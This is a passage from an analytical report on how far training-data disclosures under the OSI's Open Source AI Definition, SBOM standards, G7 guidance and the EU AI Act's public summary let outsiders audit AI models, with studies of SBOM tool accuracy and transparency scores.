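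The last row of the table matters most for an audit. When a rebuilt program doesn't match the original, programmers can usually trace the difference to something like a stray timestamp, and if they can't, they have reason to suspect tampering. A rebuilt model always differs, and the auditor can't trace the difference to a specific cause. In the forum thread *The Missing Third Leg*, a participant who had helped write Debian's unofficial machine-learning policy described the same problem for researchers. If a researcher changes the training code of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and also has to use different data, either change could explain an improvement. The participant had coined the term "ToxicCandy" with such cases in mind.

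The OSI defends the Data Information requirement by comparing it to reproducible builds. The Open Source Definition has never required such builds, and the OSI argues that Data Information likewise enables full reproducibility without mandating it. Software does work this way. Debian's volunteers were able to make most of their packages reproducible, often long after the original release, because they had the source. Outsiders could do something similar for a model trained entirely on public data, as long as copies of the data survive and the training can be repeated exactly. They can't do this for a model trained on private hospital notes, because a description of the data doesn't give them the notes.

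Even a perfect match wouldn't settle claims about permission or consent, since it shows only which inputs went into the result.

### The dispute over the "preferred form"

If training data is part of the "preferred form" that the Open Source Definition requires, then a developer who only describes the data has withheld some of the source. People in free software made this argument years before the OSI began its work on AI. *Corresponding source for a machine-learning data set* (2018), a message on a Debian mailing list, quotes the developer Ian Jackson as writing that "the source code is the training data" for a pretrained neural network. He added that probably nobody could redistribute such networks under the GPL without supplying all of the data.

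When the OSAID came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is how a model "gets programmed", so a definition that allows secret data "makes no sense". Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, argues that it applies to AI unchanged, with the training data as source code, so AI never needed a separate definition, according to Cassel (2024) in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*.

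The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which created the GPL, sets a strict test for calling an application free but is more lenient about using one that fails it. FOSS Force, an open-source news site, quotes the FSF's position that a machine-learning application is free only if "all its training data and the related scripts" respect users' freedoms. In slides from 2025, the FSF said that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. The FSF accepts that developers may have valid moral reasons to keep some data private, such as medical records. As Maffulli quotes it, the FSF would call such an application nonfree, though using it "could be ethically excusable".

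Kühn, a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, objects mainly that the OSAID doesn't require developers to let the public reproduce the scientific process of building a system. He blames the OSI's decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless, which he thinks favoured companies that already had systems to label. He is less certain than Schneier about the right answer. He believes that publicly available, freely licensed training data is the ideal and the preferred form for modification, but he doesn't know whether it is the only acceptable form. A model compresses its data into a table of numbers, which he finds "philosophically much more complicated" than a compiled program. He expects the best minds in the field to need at least a decade to settle the question, and he wanted the OSI to reissue the text as recommendations in the meantime.

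Debian has to decide which models it can ship, and in 2025 a developer proposed a project-wide vote on the question. An appendix to the proposal noted that some models may comply with the OSAID and still fail the proposed rule. Stefano Zacchiroli, a former Debian leader, wrote during the debate that he considered non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code. *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) replied that Debian is unusual in applying its principles to everything it distributes. Many other projects apply theirs only to executable code, and ship a free game engine with artwork that Debian would reject. The proposer withdrew the motion in May 2025, before anyone voted.

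The OSI replies that training data and source code serve different purposes. People write the Linux kernel line by line, and others can reliably rebuild the binary from that code. A language model acquires its abilities during training, in ways that its creators struggle to predict or repeat. The OSI accepts that data is important for studying a model, but says practitioners don't necessarily use it to modify one. A participant in the forum thread *Training data access* goes further and says that a trained model isn't analogous to binary code, because its operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the data.

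Practice partly supports the OSI's loose rule on data. Developers have made thousands of modified versions of Llama by training the published weights further, without seeing Meta's training data. But they also did it without Meta's training code. Maffulli lists this among the criticisms of the OSAID, since it suggests that the definition is too restrictive about code. If the form people use to modify a model decides what must be released, the Llama example counts against the OSI's strict rule on code as much as it supports the loose rule on data.

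I think the preferred form for modifying a model depends on the modification. A company can work from the weights to give a model a friendlier tone, but to remove the influence of pirated textbooks, it has to know which textbooks were in the data and, to be sure the influence is gone, retrain without them. The OSI's FAQ addresses this second kind of change when it suggests that others could drop the non-public data and train a new system on the rest.

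### What each answer would give an auditor

If the Open Source AI Definition required developers to release their training data, as its critics want, auditors could search the data for a given book instead of relying on the developer's summary. They would still need evidence that the model was trained on that dataset and nothing else. The rule would also cover fewer models. A company that trained its model on private hospital notes would lose the open-source label, and the FSF's allowance for medical data doesn't require the company to describe what it keeps private. Auditors would therefore have much better evidence about the models that met the rule, but possibly none about the others.

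Even if the OSI is right about the preferred form for modifying a model, little follows for auditing, because an auditor wants to study the model, not change it. The OSI says in its own FAQ that open data provides "the best way to enable users to study the system", so auditors without that data are left with second-best evidence. A critic in the forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* raised a related objection to comparing private data with proprietary system libraries. Users can run the free text editor Emacs on Apple's macOS and verify how it behaves without seeing Apple's code. The critic argued that they can't do the same for a model trained on inaccessible data, because that data shapes everything the model produces.

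The OSI nevertheless expects people to rely on Data Information for checks that resemble an audit. The OSI said in its 2025 conference report that developers who build on a model need enough information to verify copyright clearance, comply with data protection law and guard against poisoned data, meaning text that an attacker planted to corrupt the model. A hospital that builds on the medical model would copy the developer's account of patient consent into its own compliance file. If that account is false, the hospital's file will also be false, and the hospital will have no better way to find out.

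### Who has judged models so far

The volunteer reviews of 2024 are still the best-known attempt to apply the definition. The OSI lists these results:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), Olmo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

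The models in the middle row had a licensing problem that their developers could fix by changing a document. Those in the bottom row lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The volunteers looked for components and read licences, so a pass means that they found the documents they were looking for, not that anyone compared a data description with the data. The OSI calls the results "a learning moment" and says they "are not certifications of any kind".

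It has since invited the public to continue the work on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In a post there, *How to contribute*, nickvidal asks people to submit AI systems, evaluate them together and vote for the ones they like most, including with emojis.

Other organisations grade openness by degrees. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework divides an AI release into 17 components and sorts models into three classes, from least to most demanding: Class III (Open Model), Class II (Open Tooling) and Class I (Open Science). As *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* explains, Class I requires the raw training datasets, intermediate checkpoints and log files, so a model can satisfy the OSAID without reaching it. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose developer released the weights and training methods but not the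 data, received a Class III rating in January 2025.

Class I would be very useful to an auditor, since the logs and checkpoints record how the training went. But confirming that a developer has published a log doesn't show that the log is genuine. The framework also doesn't guarantee that an outsider who rebuilds the model from all 17 components will get the same weights.

The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, grew out of an earlier project called Opening up ChatGPT. A discussion page on the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* lists the earlier project's 14 criteria, which cover availability, documentation and access. They include separate scores for the base model's data and the data for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for good answers. Separate scores help auditors see when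 a developer has documented its web crawl thoroughly but left out the conversations it used afterwards, a gap that a single overall grade would hide. Both the index and the Linux Foundation's framework are document audits, because they measure what a developer has released.

The FSF takes a strict position, but its public directory evaluates only the software in machine-learning applications. Less formal judgments suggest that few models would do well under any of these schemes. EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026) reports that at a June 2026 workshop, participants in a European open-source forum named the Swiss model Apertus, Olmo and some Hugging Face projects as the truly open ones. Many vendors also reject the OSI's authority. Its slides quote Meta as saying that "there is no single open source AI definition", and Perens told FOSS Force a year after the launch that most AI vendors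 hadn't accepted the OSI as an authority.

### Where the OSI stands now

The OSI has treated version 1.0 as unfinished from the start. In his slides, Maffulli called it "a conversation starter" and set out a plan to collect complaints in 2025 and fix the major issues by the last quarter of 2026. Kühn had predicted that the OSI would find it hard to tighten the rules, because companies that relied on version 1.0 would lose a label they already had.

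The clearest sign of how the data requirement might change comes from the G7 group of large economies. Its digital ministers approved a non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* in Paris on 29 May 2026, and OSI staff helped to draft it. The G7 text sorts AI into four tiers:

- Weights Available AI comes with weights and the code to run it, under a licence that restricts use.
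- Open Weights AI comes with the same components under an open-source licence.
- Open Source AI adds the training code and the training data, except where sharing the data is "legally or technically impossible". The developer must then provide Data Information about the missing part.
- Open Source AI with Open Data has no such exception.

The third tier is stricter than the OSAID, as the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledged in its announcement. The medical company could no longer just link to its encyclopedia dump, because nothing prevents it from sharing a copy. It would also have to justify withholding the journals and hospital notes. An auditor could then ask to see the clause in the publisher's contract that forbids redistribution. It is less clear whether a dataset's size could count as a technical reason not to share it.

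For data that stays private, the G7 adopted the OSAID's wording almost unchanged, so the problems with "sufficiently detailed" and "complete" remain. Its published glossary also says that the information "must should include" a complete description, so readers can't tell whether the description is required or recommended. The analyst firm RedMonk notes that the ministers call the meaning of open-source AI "contested", and reads this as an implicit rejection of the existing definitions. The ministers describe openness as a spectrum, while the OSI uses a pass-or-fail threshold.

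In October 2026 the OSI began its Open Source AI Salons, small meetings about the definition's effects and future. It held the first with Duke University in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October and scheduled another in Barcelona for 27 October. Open Source Initiative's *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026* (2026) lists the Raleigh meeting's aims as seeding a research agenda and advancing the definition's "practical implementation". Attendance was by invitation, and the OSI runs the salons under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. On 1 December 2026 the OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026) page still linked to version 1.0 as the definition and listed no draft of a successor.

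## What software bills of materials can and cannot show

The OSI doesn't prescribe a format for Data Information, so one developer can publish a detailed table and another a few paragraphs in a research paper. Software suppliers have a more standard way to describe a product, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the product's components with details that identify each one. SBOMs are the closest thing ordinary software has to Data Information, and researchers have measured how often these lists are right.

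### How an SBOM works

Most programs contain a lot of other people's code. A programmer who needs to compress files installs a free library and the libraries it depends on, and a finished product can contain thousands of components that its maker never chose individually. The maker usually creates the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of these components, by running a tool that scans the source code or the compiled program. A customer can also create one by scanning a program it has received.

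Customers use SBOMs mainly to find components with security flaws. In December 2021, for example, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free library for recording what a program does. A hospital with an SBOM for every product it ran could have searched them for the affected versions of Log4j, then patched only the products that listed one. Prado, Boinot and colleagues explain in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that organisations typically find flawed components by comparing their component lists with public databases of known flaws.

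The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies issued the current American guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026. Under this guidance, customers should also be able to conclude that a product is safe from a flaw if its SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. That conclusion is reliable only if the SBOM is complete. Similarly, a developer's list of training sources can support a claim to have used no pirated books only if the list leaves nothing out.

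The US government first set minimum contents for SBOMs in 2021, with seven fields. CISA (2025) added four more in an August 2025 draft revision, and the final 2026 version has 17. The table shows them with values from an SBOM for deepface, a face-recognition project. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prints part of that SBOM. The example component is facenet-pytorch, a library that deepface uses.

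| Field | Introduced | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component name | 2021 | facenet-pytorch |
| Component version | 2021 | 2.5.3 |
| Component producer (formerly supplier) | 2021 | Tim Esler, recorded as "author" |
| Component identifier | 2021 | pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3 |
| Dependency relationship | 2021 | deepface includes facenet-pytorch |
| Component licence | 2025 draft | MIT |
| Component hash value | 2025 draft | Not shown; an invented one would be 9c1e…47b2 |
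| Component hash algorithm | 2026 | Not shown; SHA-256 is a common choice |
| SBOM author | 2021 | Not shown |
| SBOM timestamp | 2021 | 17 October 2024 |
| Tool name | 2025 draft | cdxgen |
| Tool version | 2026 | 10.10.4 |
| Generation context (before, during or after compilation) | 2025 draft | Not shown |
| Format name and version (two fields) | 2026 | CycloneDX 1.5 |
| SBOM version | 2026 | 1 |
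| SBOM author's signature | 2026 | Not shown |

The identifier is a package URL, which gives the registry (here PyPI, the main source of Python packages), the package and the version. The standards body Ecma International approved this format in December 2025, according to AboutCode's *News*. With a common identifier, software can look up a component without having to determine whether two similar names refer to the same thing.

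The 2026 guidance also asks authors to state whether a missing value is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. This rule would be useful in Data Information. If the medical company omitted the licensing terms for its hospital notes, an auditor would learn whether it didn't know them or chose not to disclose them.

### The list, the hash and the signed build statement

An SBOM can come with three kinds of evidence, which an outsider has to check in different ways.

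A software bill of materials (SBOM) records what its writer says is in a program. An outsider who has the program can check it for components the SBOM omits, and CISA suggests doing so with source-code repositories or tools that analyse compiled programs. CISA places confirming an SBOM's accuracy and completeness outside the scope of the minimum elements. No comparable tool can recover a list of training datasets from a model's weights.

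A hash ties an entry to a particular file. If the deepface entry included one, anyone could download facenet-pytorch 2.5.3 from PyPI, compute its hash and compare the two. A match would show that the entry refers to that exact file, but not that deepface contains it.

A signed build statement records how a program was built. The best-known scheme, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), comes from an industry group for open-source security. In its stronger forms, a build service records which source code it received, which settings it used, which dependencies it fetched and the hash of the finished file, then signs the record with a secret key. An outsider can use the matching public key to check that the service signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, and can check that the hash matches the downloaded program. For everything else, the outsider has to trust the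 build service or rebuild the program. SLSA treats the list of dependencies as a best effort, so a valid statement can omit some.

The SBOM author's signature in the table is weaker evidence than a build statement, because a supplier can sign a false list. The signature shows only who signed the list and that the list hasn't changed since.

The operator of a data centre could sign a similar statement about a training run, with hashes of the training code, the datasets and the finished weights. An outsider could check the signature and, if the weights are public, their hash, but would need a copy of a dataset to check its hash. The OSAID doesn't require such a statement.

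### How accurate SBOMs are

Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 popular projects in C/C++, Java and Python, first in October 2024 and again a year later with newer versions of the tools. This produced 55,444 SBOMs. After removing differences in notation, they compared the packages that each pair of tools listed for the same project. In 2024 the average agreement was 7.84% for C/C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. A year later it was slightly lower for all three. On average, the new version of a tool agreed with the old one on only about half of the packages.

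To see which lists were right, researchers checked 100 small Python projects by hand, reading the configuration files and every instruction that imports other code. They found 660 packages. GitHub's tool did best, with 74% accuracy and 59% completeness, but it gave usable results for only 36 projects. The tool cdxgen came second, with 30% accuracy and 43% completeness. The low accuracy may partly reflect disagreement about whether to count indirect dependencies, the libraries that other libraries bring in.

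*Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the output of four tools with its own reference lists. For Python and Java, Microsoft's tool was both more accurate and more complete than GitHub's, even though it listed fewer components. In the hand-checked projects, Microsoft's tool had been only 15% accurate and 24% complete. Such scores evidently depend on how researchers establish the right answer. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) tries to solve this problem with test cases whose components the researchers know in advance.

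Prado and colleagues studied why the tools disagree, using lockfiles from 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects as their reference. A lockfile is a package manager's automatic record of the exact version of everything it has selected for installation.

| Tool | Share of JavaScript packages found | Share of Rust packages found |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
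| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

Syft and Trivy scored badly on JavaScript mainly because they left out development dependencies, which programmers use to build and test a program but not to run it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 development packages. That list might satisfy a customer worried about flaws in the running program, but someone investigating an attack on the build process would miss most of the evidence. Other gaps were arbitrary, such as cdxgen skipping any folder called "examples". Prado and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the standards, which specify how to describe a component but not which components to include.

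The OSAID has a similar problem with "all data used for training". The medical company might filter its web crawl with a small model that it trained on 100,000 pages its staff had labelled as good or bad. Those pages determine which web text the medical model learns from. Some developers would list them and others would not, much as SBOM tools differ over whether to include development dependencies.

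When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports more favourable results for the same tools. With lockfiles available, their lists matched the reference fully on names and versions. The two studies probably differ on which dependencies belong in the reference. Both suggest that a tool can list components well when another program has already recorded them. An AI developer could keep an equivalent record of every file a training run loads, but the OSAID does not require one.

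Tools also disagree about vulnerabilities. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) describes a study by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine tools found from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. The literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) reports that tools produced different findings even when they analysed identical SBOMs.

Researchers could find all these errors because they had the code and could run several tools on it. For the hospital notes, an outsider has only the company's list and no data to check it against.

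### Bills of materials for data

An ordinary SBOM needn't mention training data. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate, and a finished model runs without its training data. The agency's hash field covers executable files, and its guidance lets SBOM authors exclude files that aren't code. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need more information, such as data cards, but adds no fields for it.

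*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) lists poor coverage of AI as a limitation of current frameworks. Several organisations have been adding fields to fix this.

Version 3 of SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, added separate profiles for datasets and AI models. A dataset entry can record the data's type and size, how it was collected and processed, known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Another field links a model to the datasets it was trained on. According to SPDX, auditors might request these records to review the datasets behind an AI system. But the *Dataset* profile's conformance rules concern only licences. Each dataset must have one licence that its supplier declared and one that the SBOM's author concluded applies. A draft ISO edition of the standard also treats software, datasets and AI as separate points of compliance,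 so a supplier could conform for software without describing any data.

CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, has component types for models and data. A model's entry can include a model card that lists its training datasets, and a dataset's entry can list its owners and describe any sensitive content.

Croissant, which the AI industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, helps software load datasets automatically. It records where each file is, its hash and how the records inside are organised. An extension covers collection, labelling and personal information. Croissant works well for published datasets, but it does not describe their use in a particular model.

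In 2025, the standards body OASIS formed a committee to develop data provenance standards drafted by the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. The draft has fields for the source of the data, the method of collection, the licence and the location of consent documents. The consent field would be especially useful to an auditor of the hospital notes because it would point to evidence that the OSAID doesn't require.

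The latest government work is the *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. This document, which is separate from the G7 ministers' text on AI openness, lists ten elements for datasets: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and licence.

The table matches the items in Data Information with the G7's elements and the fields in SPDX 3.

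| Data Information item | G7 element | SPDX 3 field |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Provenance (origin and creator) | Supplier and originator |
| Scope and characteristics | Content, statistical properties, sensitivity | Type, size, known bias, sensitive personal information |
| How the developer obtained the data | Provenance (collection methods) | Data collection process |
| How the developer selected the data | No separate element; curation steps come under provenance | None of its own |
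| Labelling procedures | Provenance (labelling steps) | None of its own |
| Processing and filtering | Provenance (processing and curation steps), dependency relationship (software used) | Data preprocessing |
| Public data and where to get it | Identifier, such as a web address | Download location, availability |
| Third-party data and where to get it, including for a fee | Identifier; none for a fee | Download location; none for a fee |
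| Unshareable data | Description can mark a dataset as private; none for the reason | Confidentiality level; none for the reason |
| "All" data used for training | None | A marker that the list of training datasets is complete |

Most of the Data Information items have a place in the G7's list, although five of them share the provenance element. The list has no element for the fee, which matters for the journal archive because an auditor needs to know who sells it and on what terms. The most serious gap, in the last row, is that a developer could fill in all ten G7 elements for three of its four datasets, and a reader couldn't tell from the document that the fourth was missing. SPDX lets the author mark the list as complete, and CycloneDX has a similar marker. Marking the list this way commits the author to the claim that it is complete but doesn't ensure that the claim is true.

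Having a field also doesn't ensure that developers enter anything useful. The G7 gives "web crawling" as an example of a collection method, which is about as informative as the medical company's weak entry, "Publicly available web pages". But the G7's elements for hashes, licences and sensitivity would give an auditor information that the OSAID doesn't mention.

### What a hash can prove about data

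The G7's example of a dataset hash is "the hash over the dataset file". This suits the medical company's encyclopedia dump, a fixed file that anyone can download. If an outsider's copy has the hash that the company published, both are referring to exactly the same text.

The web crawl is harder to check. Common Crawl's snapshots are fixed files too, so the company could publish their hashes. But to check a hash of the 400 million pages left after filtering, an outsider would have to rerun the filters and get an identical result. If a newer version of one library removed a stray space from a single page, the outsider's hash would be completely different from the company's. It would be just as different if the company had secretly added a million pirated books, so the outsider couldn't tell from a mismatch which had happened.

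Wang and colleagues found that two SBOM tools gave different hashes for what appeared to be the same licence file in one project. They blamed inconsistent file naming and a lack of instructions for reproducing the hashes.

The company could do better by publishing a hash for every page. At 32 bytes each, 400 million SHA-256 hashes would take up 12.8 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. An outsider who reran the filters could then compare the resulting hashes with the published ones and find the one page that differed. The writer who wants to know whether the model learned from her blog could hash her posts and look for those hashes in the published list, provided she first cleaned the text exactly as the company had.

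If the company didn't want to publish the whole list, it could publish a single hash instead. It would combine the page hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until only one was left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. For 400 million pages this takes 29 rounds, because 2²⁹ is about 537 million. The company could later prove that a given page was on the list by supplying 29 of the intermediate hashes, which total less than a kilobyte. It couldn't quietly add or remove a page after publication, because that would change the final hash.

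All of this establishes only which pages are on a list. Showing that the model trained on those pages and nothing else requires records from the training run itself, such as hashes of individual training steps.

An outsider has no copy of the hospital notes to check against a published hash, which the company could have computed from any file. The hospitals have the original notes, but these would give different hashes because the company removed patients' names. Publishing one hash per note would also be risky because many notes are short and formulaic, so someone could guess a note's text and confirm the guess by hashing it.

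A single hash of the whole collection still has some value because it commits the company to one version. If a court later ordered the company to hand over the notes, an expert could check whether they matched the file the company hashed when it released the model. This would work only if the company had kept the file unchanged.

A hash can't expose piracy either, because an exact pirated copy of a publisher's file has the same hash as the original.

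### What the law requires

No general law in the United States requires software suppliers to publish SBOMs. The 2021 list came out of an executive order on cybersecurity. FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* (2026), a post by a compliance-software company, calls the list the reference point for White House memos on federal purchasing and for guidance on medical devices. The White House withdrew the purchasing memos in January 2026, so agencies now decide for themselves whether to ask for SBOMs. CISA states that its 2026 elements create no new requirements. The firmest American requirement is for medical devices. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of those that can connect to the internet to include an SBOM when they apply for approval. If the medical company sold its model as part of such a device, the regulator would receive a list of the device's software, but not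 necessarily of the model's training data.

The European Union goes further with its Cyber Resilience Act. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU must draw up a machine-readable SBOM covering at least the top-level dependencies, the components the product uses directly. Breaches of the Act's essential requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manufacturers keep the SBOM in their technical documentation and must show it to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Prado and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could break the law without anyone noticing, simply because of the tool it chose.

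Neither the US nor the EU rules on SBOMs require a developer to list its training data. The G7's elements for datasets are voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts them with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act but says they could help companies meet some of those duties.

### The case for a machine-readable format

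Despite these limits, publishing Data Information as a bill of materials could be useful, because a standard format would make omissions and contradictions easier to find. A program could check thousands of disclosures for empty fields in minutes. It could also flag a dataset whose content is listed as "medical records" but whose sensitivity is listed as "freely accessible data", or show which sources had disappeared between two versions of a model. The Open Source Initiative would be well placed to promote such a format because it already works with SPDX and OWASP on SBOM standards, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

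I find this argument convincing for checking whether information is present, but a full set of fields is weak evidence that the list is complete. In the JavaScript study, every component that Trivy listed had a name, a version and an identifier, yet Trivy had missed two-thirds of the packages. Wang and colleagues describe an "illusion of completeness" because all six tools filled in every field the formats require but often left out suppliers and licences.

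Numbers can reveal more than text fields can. Suppose the medical company leaves the journal archive off its list because it pirated the articles. Its remaining sources add up to 310 billion tokens, but it has announced training on 350 billion, and a simple program would detect the missing 40 billion. To hide the gap, the company has to inflate another entry. If it adds the 40 billion to the web crawl, anyone who reruns the published filters will get about 300 billion tokens instead of 340 billion. If it adds them to the 10 million hospital notes, nobody outside the company can count the tokens, but the average note grows from 500 tokens to 4,500, which a doctor would probably find suspicious.

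This check works only if developers have to report a token count for each source. Neither the OSAID nor the G7's minimum elements require one.

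## What published disclosures contain

Developers describe their training data in technical reports, model cards and, since 2025, documents that new laws require. Researchers have scored hundreds of these descriptions in document audits. The scores show how much detail developers give voluntarily and when the law requires it.

### Forty-one releases and 24 questions

Islam and Zaman ran the audit that comes closest to testing Data Information across many models. They took their questions from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a scorecard on which Stanford researchers grade AI companies for what they disclose about a model, from its data to its users. Companies had become more open by the 2024 edition, but in the 2025 edition the average score fell from 58 points out of 100 to about 40, with large gaps in what companies disclosed about data and computing.

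Islam and Zaman kept 24 yes-or-no questions from the 2025 edition, all about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. They applied them to 41 releases from 17 model families. ChatGPT extracted the evidence from the developers' reports and proposed scores. One author then checked every score against the sources, and the other checked them again. The second author could see the first one's decisions, so the audit doesn't measure how often independent reviewers would agree.

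| | Open-weight releases (27) | Open-source releases (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 24 | 5.19 | 16.07 |
| Lowest and highest score | 1 and 10 | 14 and 18 |
| Gave the size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Explained how they acquired it | 5 | 14 |
| Named the five largest public sources | 1 | 8 |
| Listed all their processing methods | 10 | 14 |
| Met the data-replicability criterion | 0 | 14 |
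| Gave the shares of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Gave the shares of each domain, such as news or code | 0 | 3 |
| Named an independent body with access to the data | 0 | 0 |

No release met all 24 requirements. Islam and Zaman grouped releases by whether the developer provided training code and data. Some of the questions cover the same things, which explains part of the wide gap between the two groups.

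The data-replicability criterion in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is the most relevant here because it comes from the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). A developer earns the point by supplying the two listings the OSAID requires, one of public data and one of third-party data. All 14 open-source releases supplied both, so the listings are clearly practical to produce. But the criterion doesn't require a complete description of all training data, which is the harder part of the OSAID's clause.

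Developers did badly on the questions about composition. None of the 14 earned the language point, which requires a developer to give the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the text and explain how it identified them. A developer can therefore tell readers where to get its data without describing its composition. Anyone who downloads a public dataset can work out the shares, but nobody outside the medical company could do this for its hospital notes.

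Developers also get points for claims that are very hard to check. Thirteen of the 14 open-source releases got the point for disclosing licensed sources, and all 14 got the point for disclosing data from the developer's own users. Under the FMTI's rules, a developer can earn these points by stating that it used no such data. That is a claim about the whole dataset. The auditors did not inspect any training data, so they could not test it, and a developer that invented its entire list of sources would have kept all its points.

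Readers can also misread a low score. No release got credit for outside access to its data, although Ai2 lets anyone download Olmo's. Credit on this question requires a named, financially independent body with direct access, and a public download link apparently didn't count.

Total scores are even less informative about data disclosure when data counts for little of the total. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used three language models to grade the public documentation of 50 AI models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%. Data counts for 15% of the score, so a developer could reveal nothing about its data and still get 85%.

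### What later releases leave out

A developer that documents one model well may document the next one worse. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases from ten model families. The later release scored lower on documentation in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. In total, the later releases lost 38 points that their predecessors had earned and gained 28 new ones.

Meta's Llama models show how a rising score can hide a loss. For Llama 1, Meta published seven named sources with their shares:

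| Source | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% |
| C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl | 15% |
| GitHub, Wikipedia and books | 4.5% each |
| arXiv | 2.5% |
| Stack Exchange | 2% |

For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources, and the score dropped from 10 to 6. It rose to 8 for Llama 3.1 because Meta explained its processing methods and hardware. Llama 3.1 still lost the points for user data and for languages, and Meta described the mix only as 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. An outsider can learn a lot from these disclosures about how Meta filtered its data, but not which sources it came from.

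Meta's Llama 1 paper named Books3, a collection of pirated books, and authors who sued Meta in July 2023 quoted the paper in their complaint. Other developers could easily conclude that detailed disclosure invites lawsuits, though the case doesn't prove that Meta's later disclosures became vaguer for that reason.

Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, although six of the 24 answers changed. Ai2 gained points for disclosing its web crawler's name, each domain's share of the data, and its hardware. It lost points for not disclosing how much computing it used, who supplied it, and whether the model derives from an earlier one. The last omission would matter most to an auditor, because a model built on an earlier one retains what that model learned from its data.

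A lost point means that the developer neither repeated the information for the new release nor stated that the old account still applied, not that it withdrew a document. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release specify which earlier descriptions still hold. Adding this to Data Information would take almost no work and would give an auditor a fixed claim about the model being audited.

### The European Union's public summary

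Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models must also publish the summary, although the Act excuses many of them from writing technical documentation for regulators and business customers.

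Providers have to fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It has three sections:

- General information covers the provider, the model, the kinds of data and their rough size.
- The list of data sources covers public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
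- Data processing covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

For text, the provider ticks one of three size bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the ranges. They would prevent the calculations that could reveal a missing source. The medical company's 350 billion tokens fall in the middle band, and would still do so if the company had secretly trained on ten times as many.

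Slaughter and May's *Just in time* points out that the template asks for little about licensed data. A provider states whether it has licences from rightsholders and what kinds of content they cover, without naming a publisher. The template asks for much more about crawled data, including the name of the crawler and the most relevant domain names. Providers are supposed to list the top 10% of domains, although MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about what that covers. If it applied to the medical company's 2 million websites, the list would have 200,000 names.

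### The first five summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a system for scoring these documents. It divides the template into 242 checks, with separate ones for whether the provider's name and contact details are present, for example. An assessor scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and important checks count for more. The results contribute to a transparency score, which reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and a usefulness score, which reflects whether readers can find, understand and act on it.

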